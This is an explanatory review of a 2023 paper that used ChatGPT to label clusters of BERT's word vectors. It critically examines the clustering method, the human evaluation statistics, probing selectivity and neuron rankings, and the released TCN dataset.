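# Using ChatGPT to label latent concepts in BERT (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023)

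## Grouping BERT's word vectors into concepts

*Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?* is a 2023 paper by Basel Mousi, Nadir Durrani and Fahim Dalvi of the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), who presented it that December at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing. The paper belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent internally. A language model such as BERT turns each word it processes into a long list of numbers. These lists fall into groups, such as one for names of tennis players and another for adverbs of frequency. The paper claims that ChatGPT can name such groups accurately, and in richer terms than human annotators had used, so researchers can study more than the few hundred groups that people have time to read. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi used it to label about 39,000 groups from five models.

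### BERT and its word vectors

Google researchers released BERT in 2018. They trained it on a large body of text by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. BERT takes in a passage and returns numbers for each word rather than a conversational reply. Other programs can use these numbers to classify the text or tag its grammar.

The version that matters here, BERT-base-cased, has 12 layers, one on top of another. A sentence first becomes a row of embeddings, vectors that do not yet depend on the surrounding words. Each layer then recomputes every vector, mixing in information from the rest of the sentence. A vector has 768 numbers at every layer, and interpretability researchers call each of the 768 positions a neuron. The vector that a layer produces for one word in one sentence is the word's contextualized representation, or word vector for short. (BERT splits rarer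 words into pieces; the QCRI group averages the pieces' vectors to get one per word.)

BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence, so each occurrence of the word has its own vector, and these vectors may not be close together. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) give the example of "trump", whose occurrences fall into different groups that each capture a different facet of the word.

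Most researchers studied what a model had learned about language by training probes, small classifiers that predict some property of a word from its vector. A probe needs labeled examples, so it can only test for categories that someone has already defined, usually parts of speech or something similarly general. The alternative was to cluster the vectors without predefined categories and pay people to examine the results. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* and found, for instance, that BERT's vectors for decimal numbers form separate clusters for percentages and sums of money. The standard part-of-speech scheme labels both "cardinal number", so a probe for that tag would have missed the distinction.

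Human annotation is slow and expensive, so the group also tried to label clusters automatically. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) compared the clusters of seven models with a large set of existing categories, based on word endings, capitalization, grammatical tags, the WordNet dictionary and a psychological word list. They counted a cluster as explained if at least 90% of it fell under one category. This method explained 47.2% of the clusters in BERT-cased, and between 43.6% and 72.4% across the seven models. Mousi and colleagues wanted ChatGPT to name the clusters it left unexplained.

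The group calls the clusters latent concepts, but its use of the term has loosened a little. Dalvi and colleagues loosely define a concept as "a group of words that are meaningful", where the meaning can lie in any linguistic relation. Examples include the names of ice-hockey teams, words that begin with "anti", and first-person singular verbs. They treat a cluster as only a candidate concept until a person has recognized the relation. Mousi and colleagues call every cluster an encoded concept because they hypothesize that the clusters reflect what the model has learned. This looser usage is convenient when there are 39,000 clusters, but it includes clusters that nobody can make sense of.

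### From sentences to clusters

Mousi and colleagues drew 250,000 sentences at random, about 5 million words, from WMT News 2018, a collection of news text used in machine translation research. They excluded words that occurred fewer than 10 times and kept 10 occurrences (tokens) of each remaining word. This left about 25,000 distinct words (types), and so about 250,000 vectors per layer. A word that occurs thousands of times in the news text counts the same in this sample as one that occurs ten times, so the clusters are better evidence of how BERT sorts its vocabulary than of how it handles running text.

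The researchers cluster each layer's vectors separately, using agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm merges two clusters at a time until K remain, where the researchers choose K beforehand. With 250,000 vectors and K set to 600, this takes 249,400 merges.

Ward's criterion determines which pair merges next. For two clusters A and B, with |A| and |B| members, the cost of a merge is

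cost(A, B) = (|A| × |B|) / (|A| + |B|) × (distance between the two means)²

and the cheapest merge goes first. As Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, explain, this minimizes the growth in the error sum of squares, which is the total squared distance between the points and the means of their clusters.

Suppose a cluster of three points can merge with either a single point at squared distance 4 from its mean or another cluster of three whose mean is at squared distance 3. Merging with the single point would increase the within-cluster sum of squares by (3 × 1)/(3 + 1) × 4 = 3, while merging with the other cluster would increase it by (3 × 3)/(3 + 3) × 3 = 4.5. Ward's criterion picks the smaller increase, so the single point joins first even though it is farther away. Because the criterion favors absorbing stray points over joining large groups, and every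 vector must be assigned to a cluster, many clusters are likely to contain a few words that do not really belong.

The procedure never undoes a merge. Finding the best partition is an NP-complete problem, and Murtagh and Legendre regard step-by-step merging as only a good heuristic. A useful by-product is that the record of merges forms a tree. Each cluster has a sibling, which is the cluster it would merge with further up the tree. In BERT, the cluster of percentages and the cluster of sums of money were siblings.

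### Choosing K

The data don't determine K, the number of clusters, so Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods for choosing it. In the elbow method, researchers plot the scatter within clusters against K and look for a bend after which more clusters stop helping. They found no bend, because the scatter kept falling as K rose toward values at which many clusters had fewer than five words. The silhouette method scores how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Its best score was at K = 10, which would put most of the vocabulary into a few large clusters.

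So they tried values of K from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and chose 1,000 by eye, acknowledging that this may not be the best choice. Too large a K would have inflated the apparent agreement with traditional grammar, because even a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a perfect match for "adjective". They also reran the analysis with 600 clusters and found much the same trends across layers. Mousi and colleagues cite the range of 600 to 1,000 as a satisfactory balance and use 600.

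The trends survive a change of K, which makes claims about layers more credible. This is less helpful for judging any single cluster, because K determines how fine the concepts are. At 600, the average cluster holds a little over 400 vectors. At 1,000 it would hold 250, and some groups that had one name would need two. The total number of concepts also depends on K, so it isn't a discovery about BERT. Five models with 13 sets of vectors each (12 layers and the embeddings) and 600 clusters per set make 39,000, the size of the released collection.

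### Memory, and cheaper ways to cluster

The sample is small because the method compares every vector with every other, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of vectors. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that 200,000 vectors would need about 400 GB. They chose not to shorten the vectors first, with a technique such as principal component analysis, because they feared losing information.

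*Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) compares agglomerative clustering, which needs a table of the distances between all pairs of vectors, with two alternatives. The Leaders algorithm makes one pass through the data, groups vectors that lie within a set distance of an earlier one, and then runs agglomerative clustering on the averages of the groups. K-Means places K centers, assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. K-Means never needs the full table of distances.

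To score the results, they used a BERT model further trained as a part-of-speech tagger, because they expected its top layers to be organized around the tags. They measured the share of clusters with at least 95% of their words under one tag, and the share of tags with at least one such cluster. They gave each method as much data as it could process within 500 GB.

| Method | Word vectors | Clusters that match a tag | Tags with a matching cluster | Processor time | Peak memory |
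|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-Means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 9.0 hours | 13.6 GB |

The match figures are for layer 12, and the time and memory figures are averages over layers 10 to 12. K-Means also did better when both methods clustered the same 245,000 vectors. Of its clusters, 60.2% matched a tag, compared with 47.8% for agglomerative clustering, and both methods recovered 60.0% of the tags.

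This is good evidence about computing requirements but weaker evidence about quality. The score is higher when clusters match part-of-speech tags, yet the purpose of clustering was to avoid relying on such ready-made categories. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) had three language models rank the methods by how well each one's concepts fitted a classifier's prediction on a given text. Hierarchical clustering ranked ahead of K-Means in 7 of the 9 combinations of model and dataset in their main results. Their own method, which trains a small network to replace each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings. It also needed less memory, using 2.5 GB of graphics memory for 500,000 vectors, compared with 17.5 GB for K-Means. Hierarchical clustering used 229 GB of ordinary memory for 200,000 vectors and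 failed beyond that.

More data may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Hawasly and colleagues clustered one layer of Llama 2, a larger language model from Meta, with the full data and again without the words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. The filter halved the data, and the share of tags with a matching cluster fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. Part of that drop is probably due to the removal of very common words, since tags such as "determiner" consist almost entirely of them. Still, the ChatGPT study used the most computationally demanding of these methods, with a sample small enough for that method to handle, and a larger sample might well have revealed concepts that its 39,000 clusters lack.

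### The clusters that people labeled

Mousi and colleagues measured ChatGPT against a human standard from Dalvi and colleagues' 2022 study. The clusters in that study differ somewhat from those in the 2023 paper. The 2022 sample had about 210,000 tokens, excluding function words and words that occurred more than 10 times, and the number of clusters (K) was 1,000.

Three annotators reviewed 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's final layer (the 2023 paper gives the number as 269). They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with the sentences its words came from, and judged whether it was meaningful. If it was, they added a new label or chose an existing one. They also judged whether the cluster and its sibling would form a meaningful group together, as American rock bands and British rock bands form the group rock bands. A consolidation step then settled disagreements.

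They found 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) and 142 of the 187 sibling pairs meaningful. They produced 174 distinct labels, of which 152 describe meaning, 11 word form, 10 morphology and one syntax. Each label runs from general to specific, as in "SEM:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster can have several labels. Some clusters suggested bias. One grouped Moms, Granny and Aunt with housekeeper, Maid and Nanny, although the sentences did not indicate whether the people in those jobs were women.

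How far can one trust the 87.1%? Dalvi and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 for that question. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between annotators after a correction for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The correction is large here because two people who each said "meaningful" at random 87% of the time would already agree in about 77% of cases (0.87² + 0.13²). With an observed agreement of 0.917, the formula gives roughly 0.63, close to the published value. On the scale most researchers use, "substantial" agreement begins at 0.61, so the result only just qualifies.

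The 0.61 is the average of three comparisons, each between one annotator and a consolidated answer derived from the annotators' own judgments. Comparing the annotators directly with each other could well give a lower figure. The 0.61 also measures only agreement on whether a cluster is meaningful, and annotators who agree on that can still give the cluster different names.

The collection is called BERT ConceptNet, or BCN. It includes the hand-labeled clusters and a much larger set of words labeled automatically. To create this set, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign new words to the labeled clusters, ran it over 2 million more sentences and kept only the assignments with a confidence above 0.97. This gave 997,195 labeled instances.

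Dalvi and colleagues also checked all 1,000 final-layer clusters against the traditional categories, using the same 90% rule as above. Part-of-speech tags matched the most clusters, about 30%, followed by capitalization at 23%. No other category matched more than 10%. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the figure rose to 50%, so many of the unmatched clusters had mixed narrower tags, such as singular and plural nouns for food. Even a matching category can be uninformative, as with the percentages and sums of money. But hand labeling cost too much to extend beyond the final layer, so they used the traditional categories instead for the layers below it.

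## How ChatGPT labeled the clusters and how reliable the labels are

### The prompt

To label a cluster, Mousi and colleagues sent ChatGPT a list of the cluster's words and asked for "a short and concise label" that best described them. The only other text in the prompt told ChatGPT that it was a large language model trained by OpenAI. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it included no worked examples. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0 so that the same list would get much the same label each time.

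ChatGPT labeled each cluster from its list of words, without the sentences they came from, which kept the cost down. BCN's annotators had been able to read those sentences. The rest of the list usually makes it clear which sense of a word is meant, but often not when the list contains only numbers.

The prompt also gave ChatGPT no way to decline, whereas BCN's annotators could answer that a cluster was not meaningful or that they couldn't judge it. ChatGPT had to give the label that "best describes" a list of words, and even a random list has one. Some of the group's later prompts told ChatGPT to answer "NA" when the words had nothing of the relevant kind in common.

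Two later studies gave the model more context and a way to mark clusters as unclear. In *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024), ChatGPT named clusters of Twitter biographies from the top 10 words and 20 sample biographies, and was told to return "None" if a cluster seemed random or impossible to name. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) gave a language model up to 20 frequent tokens from each cluster, four sentence contexts and the ten most frequent predictions of the next token. A separate prompt then sorted the concepts into semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. The paper treats the resulting labels as "hypotheses for inspection", which seems the right way to treat the 2023 labels too.

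### The human evaluation

Three annotators judged ChatGPT's labels for 269 BCN clusters. For each cluster, they saw a word cloud, sample sentences and the label. They decided whether the label was acceptable, whether an acceptable label was also precise, and whether ChatGPT's label was better or worse than the one in BCN.

| Question | Majority verdicts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT's label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
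| If acceptable, is it precise? | 181 precise, 60 imprecise | 0.34 |
| Which label is better? | ChatGPT's 82, equal 121, human 58, no majority 8 | 0.56 |

The evaluators accepted 90.7% of the labels, but the standard for acceptance was low. Under QCRI's *Annotation Instructions Tutorial*, written for the evaluators, a label was "unacceptable" only if it was irrelevant, and was acceptable even if it "could be better". The share of precise labels is more informative. Mousi and colleagues report that 75% of the acceptable labels were precise, which is about 67% of all 269 labels.

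The evaluators agreed much less about precision than about acceptability. Because one answer was much more common than the other, a kappa of 0.34 means that two evaluators gave the same answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 63% expected by chance. The 67% figure is therefore rough, and three other evaluators might have produced a noticeably higher or lower one.

The evidence that ChatGPT's labels are better than the human labels in BCN is borderline. Mousi and colleagues write that ChatGPT did as well as or better than BCN in 75.5% of cases, a figure that combines 82 wins with 121 ties. Counted the same way, the human labels did as well or better in 66.5% of cases. Without the ties, ChatGPT won by 82 to 58. By a sign test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time if the two kinds of label were equally good and each of the 140 verdicts were a coin toss.

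Even this lead may come mostly from clusters that people hadn't named. The 269 clusters include 26 that BCN's annotators had found uninterpretable, and Mousi and colleagues count ChatGPT's label as a success for 21 of them. They don't report how those clusters were judged in the comparison. If all 21 are among ChatGPT's 82 wins, it leads by only 61 to 58 on the clusters that people had named.

The comparison was not blind. According to the tutorial, the evaluators chose between "LLM is Better", "Equivalent" and "Human is Better", so they knew where each label came from. The format would probably have revealed the source anyway, since BCN has "SEM:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey" where ChatGPT would write something like "Terms related to ice hockey". Some evaluators may have preferred ChatGPT's phrase just because it was easier to read.

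A later blind test suggests that machine labels can beat human labels without this sort of help. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports 402 paired comparisons between human labels and labels from an automated pipeline, for concepts in a different kind of model. The pipeline's label scored higher with probability 0.62. The pipeline is newer than the 2023 ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about the BCN comparison.

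On the 2023 evidence, ChatGPT's labels were about as good as the human ones. This falls short of the paper's claim that they were richer, but it is enough for the paper's purpose, because the 39,000 clusters would otherwise have gone unlabeled, since nobody was going to pay annotators to read them all.

### Where the human labels were better

Mousi and colleagues examined the 58 clusters where the evaluators preferred the human label. For 10 of them, ChatGPT had returned no label because OpenAI's content filters had blocked the request. One of these clusters contained words about crime and assault.

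The ten failures are under 4% of the 269 clusters, but they aren't random. A filter for harmful content will mostly remove clusters about violence, abuse and hate, which researchers studying bias or toxicity need most. Mousi and colleagues themselves suggest using the labels to check whether a model has learned concepts that involve toxic language.

In another 8 clusters, the words shared a grammatical or orthographic property, but ChatGPT labeled them by meaning. For example, it labeled a cluster of third-person singular present-tense verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles", which fits the news text the words came from about as well as it fits the cluster.

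For the remaining 40 clusters, the researchers added 10 sentences to the prompt, and 11 labels improved. (The paper's appendix gives 9 of 38 instead, but both are about a quarter.) For example, the label for a cluster of cricket scores changed from "Numerical Data" to "Cricket Scores" when the prompt included sentences about innings and bowlers. Adding sentences did not help with a cluster of American rock bands and musicians.

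Missing context explains some of the remaining errors but probably not most of them. The reported gain also covers only clusters where ChatGPT's labels had already been judged worse. Adding sentences to every prompt might improve many of the 60 imprecise labels, or it might shift some good labels toward the topics of the sample sentences.

The group wrote two specialized prompts for properties of form. One asks for an n-gram, a run of characters that the words share, such as an ending. The other asks for their common part of speech. These are the prompts that allow "NA". They can recover properties that the default prompt misses, but somebody has to know which prompt to use for a cluster, which is already a large part of labeling it.

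Running all three prompts on every cluster and discarding the "NA" answers would triple the number of requests, and many clusters would still have two or three valid answers with no rule for choosing among them. The group also tried a prompt that asked for keywords, but it failed.

### Meaning before form

The default prompt favors labels about meaning more strongly than the 8 losses indicate. Mousi and colleagues sorted the human and ChatGPT labels by type. People described 16.7% of the clusters (about 45) by a lexical property, such as being abbreviations or containing a hyphen, while ChatGPT did so for 1.1% (about 3). Labels about meaning made up 68.4% of the human set and 85.5% of ChatGPT's.

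The human figure is more striking because Dalvi and colleagues had told their annotators to look for meaning first, then syntax, then anything else. The annotators still found dozens of clusters that the form of the words seemed to describe better.

This lost ChatGPT few comparisons, partly because two quite different labels can both fit the same cluster. ChatGPT named some clusters of hyphenated items "Tennis Scores" or "Football scores". 6-4 is a tennis score and also contains a hyphen, so an evaluator has no reason to reject either description. A cluster in BCN can have both kinds of label. For example, one made up of words like "12-year-old" is labeled as hyphenated, as ending in "-year-old", as adjectives and as ages. ChatGPT had to give one short label, and it nearly always described the meaning.

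The choice of label matters for understanding BERT, which may have grouped these items because they are sports scores or because they are short strings of digits around a hyphen. Reading the word list can't settle this, but checking where BERT places hyphenated numbers that aren't scores, such as ranges of years, could.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasons. They point out that an interpretation can have one property without the other, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. They were writing about explanations of a model's decisions, but the distinction also applies to cluster labels. A label is plausible if it looks right to someone reading the words, and faithful if it names the property that the model's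 vectors actually reflect. If the words are grouped because they contain a hyphen, the label "Tennis Scores" is plausible but unfaithful. All three questions in the 2023 evaluation measure plausibility.

Newer models may also be weaker at syntactic labels. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports on labels that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gave to clusters from models of program code. With tailored prompts, annotators accepted 95.8% of the labels. They judged 83.2% of the semantic labels better than the human ones, but only 38.4% of the syntactic labels. The gap runs in the same direction as in the BERT study, but this isn't a clean replication because the material and prompts differ.

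### Labels that repeat

Some of ChatGPT's labels were correct but uninformative. Mousi and colleagues also had it label clusters from a model trained for part-of-speech tagging, and it labeled 10 of 13 noun clusters "Nouns".

Each of those labels would pass the human evaluation, since the words are nouns. But the label doesn't show why the clustering algorithm separated the ten groups. They might differ in topic, grammatical number or capitalization, or the boundaries might be arbitrary results of the choice of K. The evaluators looked at one cluster at a time, so they had no chance to notice that a label also fitted nine others.

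In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), researchers checked by hand whether each label uniquely identified its cluster. The most reliable way to get distinct labels was to include distinguishing key words and phrases in the prompt. Mousi and colleagues showed ChatGPT one cluster's word list at a time. It seems possible to adapt the remedy for BERT by showing ChatGPT the word lists of two sibling clusters together and asking what separates them.

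### The clusters that people could not name

The paper's boldest claim about label quality is that ChatGPT correctly labeled 21 of the 26 concepts that human annotators had deemed uninterpretable. Mousi and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's skill at processing large amounts of text.

This could well be true of some clusters. ChatGPT was trained on far more text than any annotator has read, and a list of minor politicians from one country might look like noise to a person who has never heard of them. Also, BCN's annotators only just reached substantial agreement on which clusters were meaningful, so a second group of people might have found meaning in a few of the "uninterpretable" ones.

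The evaluation can't distinguish such discoveries from labels that merely sound right. BCN's annotators had to find a pattern themselves, while the 2023 evaluators had to decide whether a proposed pattern fitted, and it is much easier to agree with a pattern than to find one. QCRI ran these clusters as a separate task, *BCN LLM Concept labeling (Uninterpretable Concepts)*, with three answers per cluster. On its *NeuroX Projects* page, it describes the job as judging whether ChatGPT's labels "are correct". But the evaluators had only the words, the sentences and their own sense of fit to judge by. Nobody used a label to predict which unseen words belonged to the cluster.

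Such a test matters because a vague enough label fits almost anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. A simple control would have been to have ChatGPT label lists of random words, mix those labels in with the real ones and count how many of the random-word labels the evaluators accepted. If they accepted half of them, the result of 21 out of 26 would be much less impressive.

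*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a related control that compared how coherent each concept's words were with how well its label fitted. If the language model were inventing plausible names regardless of the words, the two scores should be only weakly related. The correlation was 0.46 for machine labels and 0.42 for human ones, which suggests that the machine labels did depend on the words.

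The 2023 figures allow only a rough version of this comparison. If the 21 successes are among the 244 acceptable labels, the evaluators accepted 81% of the labels for clusters that people couldn't name and 92% of the rest. That is a modest drop for clusters that supposedly had no pattern, so either many of them did have one or the evaluators were fairly lenient. There were only 26 such clusters, too few to tell which explanation is right.

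The 2023 evaluation also has ten fewer clusters than BCN. BCN had 279, of which 36 were uninterpretable, and the 2023 evaluation has 269, of which 26 are uninterpretable. Both have 243 meaningful clusters, so the ten missing ones all seem to be clusters that people couldn't name. The paper does not explain what happened to them. If ChatGPT had failed on all ten, its success rate on the uninterpretable clusters would fall from 81% to 58%.

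### What nobody evaluated

The main evaluation covered only labels for clusters from BERT's final layer, made with K set to 1,000. The released collection, QCRI's *Transformers Concept Net*, uses a K of 600, so even its clusters for BERT's final layer differ from the ones people checked. Mousi and colleagues did not run the same evaluation on the lower layers, the other four models or the K = 600 clusters.

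There are two reasons to expect somewhat worse labels there. First, the default prompt does worst on clusters of words that share a run of characters. Dalvi and colleagues found that these clusters dominate BERT's embedding layer and become steadily less common in the layers above, and the evaluation used only the layer where they should be rarest. Second, the released clusters are about twice as large on average as BCN's, so a single short label has more to cover.

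But Dalvi and colleagues also found clear groups by meaning in the lower layers, such as words for family relations and for directions in space, which ChatGPT should label easily. How the two effects combine is unknown, and the 90.7% is for only one layer of one model. Rating a random sample of 269 released labels, spread across the layers and models, would take about as much work as the original evaluation.

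## The released dataset and its use in probes and neuron rankings

Mousi and colleagues released the labeled clusters as Transformers Concept-Net (TCN). To demonstrate how the clusters could be used, they trained probes to detect particular concepts and looked for the neurons most associated with each concept. The clusters offer much finer categories for both uses than the usual "noun" or "person's name".

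### What the dataset contains

QCRI provides a separate download for each of five models: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa and ALBERT are variants of BERT, XLM-RoBERTa covers many languages, and XLNet learns by predicting words in varying orders. Each zip file contains the 600 clusters for each layer, ChatGPT's labels, and the sentences the clustered words came from. Anyone who doubts a label can check how the words were used in those sentences, which ChatGPT did not see.

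A reference to a cluster needs the model, the layer and the number, because the numbering restarts at every layer. In BERT, c173 is "Animals" in layer 3 and a list of football teams and stadiums in layer 12. BCN, the hand-labeled set, is a separate release with its own numbering, so c533 is a cluster of hyphenated words in BCN and "LGBTQ+" in TCN. Labels don't identify a cluster either, since 8 of 29 name clusters from BERT's final layer share the label "List of names."

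Another problem is that 12 of the 26 clusters in the paper's ALBERT results have numbers above 600, the highest being c898, even though each layer should have only 600 clusters. The researchers most likely ran these probes on an earlier clustering with a larger K. If so, the ALBERT results may not describe the clusters in the released dataset.

### Probing for a concept

Mousi and colleagues trained a separate probe, a linear classifier, for each concept, using the words in its cluster and their original sentences as examples. Each probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers in a word's vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict whether the word belongs to the concept. The researchers used 60% of the examples for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

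A probe can score well just by memorizing which words belong to a category. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label that it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their example was part-of-speech tagging with vectors from ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have memorized most of its answers, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to use linear probes, as the 2023 paper does. *Understanding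 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still defines selectivity in the same way.

One cluster from BERT's final layer, "Locations in New York City", has 205 vectors for 48 distinct words. Its probe had 644 examples, 129 of them for testing. It scored 0.95 on the test examples (about 123 correct) and 0.70 on the control task, so its selectivity was 0.25.

The paper doesn't describe the other 439 examples. If they were all counterexamples, a probe that always predicted "no" would score 0.68. The choice of counterexamples matters too, because places in New York are much easier to tell from random news words than from places in Chicago.

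Mousi and colleagues compared 17 concepts between models. In BERT, probe accuracy on these concepts ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 and selectivity from 0.06 to 0.29. Selectivity was lowest for "Names of people and places in the Middle East", where the probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. The selectivity figures are noisy. For "Spanish male names", selectivity was 0.14 on the validation examples and 0.26 on the test examples, with 81 examples in each set.

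### Why the probes were bound to do well

A probe's high accuracy in BERT is almost no evidence that ChatGPT's labels are correct. The clustering algorithm grouped the New York vectors because they lie close together in BERT's final layer. The probe has to separate those same vectors from others in that layer, which is usually easy for a compact group of points. The accuracy would still have been 0.95 if ChatGPT had given the cluster a different label.

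In the group's 2024 paper, *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict which of 600 clusters a vector belonged to, using only the clusters' numbers and no labels describing them. On held-out vectors from a BERT model trained for part-of-speech tagging, the classifier was right 84% of the time in the final layer and 100% in some lower layers.

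Selectivity doesn't remove the circularity. The control task scatters its random labels across the vector space, while a cluster's members lie close together by construction, so the real task should be easier whether or not the cluster is meaningful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related objection to control tasks. Because each word always keeps the same random label, the task bears little resemblance to natural language, and the best model for it is one that only memorizes.

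In BERT's lower layers, the real task has much the same structure. The 22 concepts probed in layer 3 have almost exactly ten vectors per distinct word, the most that the researchers sampled for any word. So nearly all of a word's sampled occurrences fell into the same cluster, and a list of words would have done about as well as a probe. The New York cluster in layer 12 has only about four vectors per word, so by that layer BERT is separating occurrences of the same word, presumably by context.

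A probe could test a label if its examples were chosen to fit the label rather than taken from the cluster. For the New York cluster, one could collect names of neighborhoods missing from it and check whether the probe classifies them as part of the concept.

### Comparing models

This objection applies less to the comparison between models. All 17 concepts are clusters from BERT's final layer, and Mousi and colleagues trained new probes for them on the other models' vectors. The clustering did not guarantee that ALBERT or XLNet would also keep these words together, so a high score for either model is evidence that it represents the same grouping.

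The table gives accuracy and selectivity for some of the concepts. The averages leave out the football cluster, for which the paper reports two different results in BERT.

| Concept | BERT accuracy | ALBERT accuracy | XLNet accuracy | BERT selectivity | ALBERT selectivity | XLNet selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations in New York City | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Sports commentary terms | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
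| Spanish male names | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Islamic terminology | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Average of 16 concepts | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

BERT's lead is expected because the clusters came from BERT. A fairer comparison is between ALBERT and XLNet. ALBERT was more accurate on 15 of the 17 concepts, but XLNet had the higher average selectivity. Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern within ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that probes could more easily identify words from the first layer. ALBERT's higher accuracy could have the same cause, particularly because many of the concepts are lists of names, which a probe can learn by recognizing the names.

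The comparison suggests that most of these BERT groupings are also easy to recover from other models. It doesn't establish which model represents them best. It also doesn't test whether ChatGPT described them correctly, because changing a grouping's name wouldn't change any number in the table.

### Ranking neurons

For the second demonstration, Mousi and colleagues scored each neuron by how differently it responds to a concept's words:

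score = mean activation on the concept's words − mean activation on random words

The method, Probeless, comes from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021). It needs only averages, with no classifier to train. The original version uses the absolute difference, so a neuron with unusually low values for a concept ranks as high as one with unusually high values. The formula in the 2023 paper has no absolute value, so if the researchers applied it as printed, they would have missed neurons with unusually low values.

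They used the final layer of a BERT model trained for part-of-speech tagging. That layer had, for example, 17 clusters of adverbs, including adverbs of time and adverbs of degree. They pooled these into one broad "adverb" concept, found its ten highest-ranked neurons, and counted how many were also in the top ten for each narrow cluster.

| Broad concept | Narrow clusters | Average overlap | Range |
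|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 17 | 0.36 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Nouns | 13 | 0.28 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Numbers | 17 | 0.23 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Adjectives | 17 | 0.21 | 0 to 0.6 |

Two random sets of ten neurons out of 768 would share 0.13 neurons on average (10 × 10 / 768), an overlap of 0.013. Even the overlap for adjectives is about 16 times that.

But random sets are too easy a baseline, because the broad concept contains the narrow ones. A neuron's mean activation for the broad concept is a weighted average of its means for the narrow ones, and so is its score if the same random words are used for each. So a neuron that scores very high for one type of adverb tends to score fairly high for adverbs in general. Some neurons may also vary so much that they rank high for almost any concept. Comparing the adverb clusters with the broad noun concept would have shown how much of the overlap is unrelated to adverbs,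 but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Training for part-of-speech tagging could also have increased the overlap, since it rewards the model for treating all adverbs alike. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers found an average overlap of 0.30 when they repeated the analysis on 29 clusters of names from the ordinary BERT.

Mousi and colleagues suggest that locating the neurons associated with a concept could let people change a model's behavior, and they cite earlier work that changed the tense of a translation system's output. They did not alter any neurons in their own study, so their rankings show only which neurons correlate with a concept.

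Antverg and Belinkov did run this sort of test, on a multilingual version of BERT, and found that a model does not always use the information it encodes. In the middle and final layers, they could typically set 200 to 300 neurons to zero without changing the model's predictions. Shifting neurons toward their average value for a different category changed predictions much more effectively. When they shifted the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest for Spanish gender in layer 2, 37% of predictions became the same word in the wrong gender. Setting the same number of neurons to zero produced no such changes.

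In most of these tests, the neurons Probeless selected were more influential than those selected by two probe-based rankings, although they were usually worse for predicting a category. That makes Probeless a sensible choice for finding neurons to alter. It is an open question whether altering the top ten neurons for adverbs of frequency, for example, would affect only those adverbs. Antverg and Belinkov found that Probeless also tends to select neurons the model uses for other properties.

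### Explaining single predictions

The group's next system, LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), uses clusters to explain why a classifier gave a particular answer. The researchers made new clusters from the training data for each task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, rather than using TCN.

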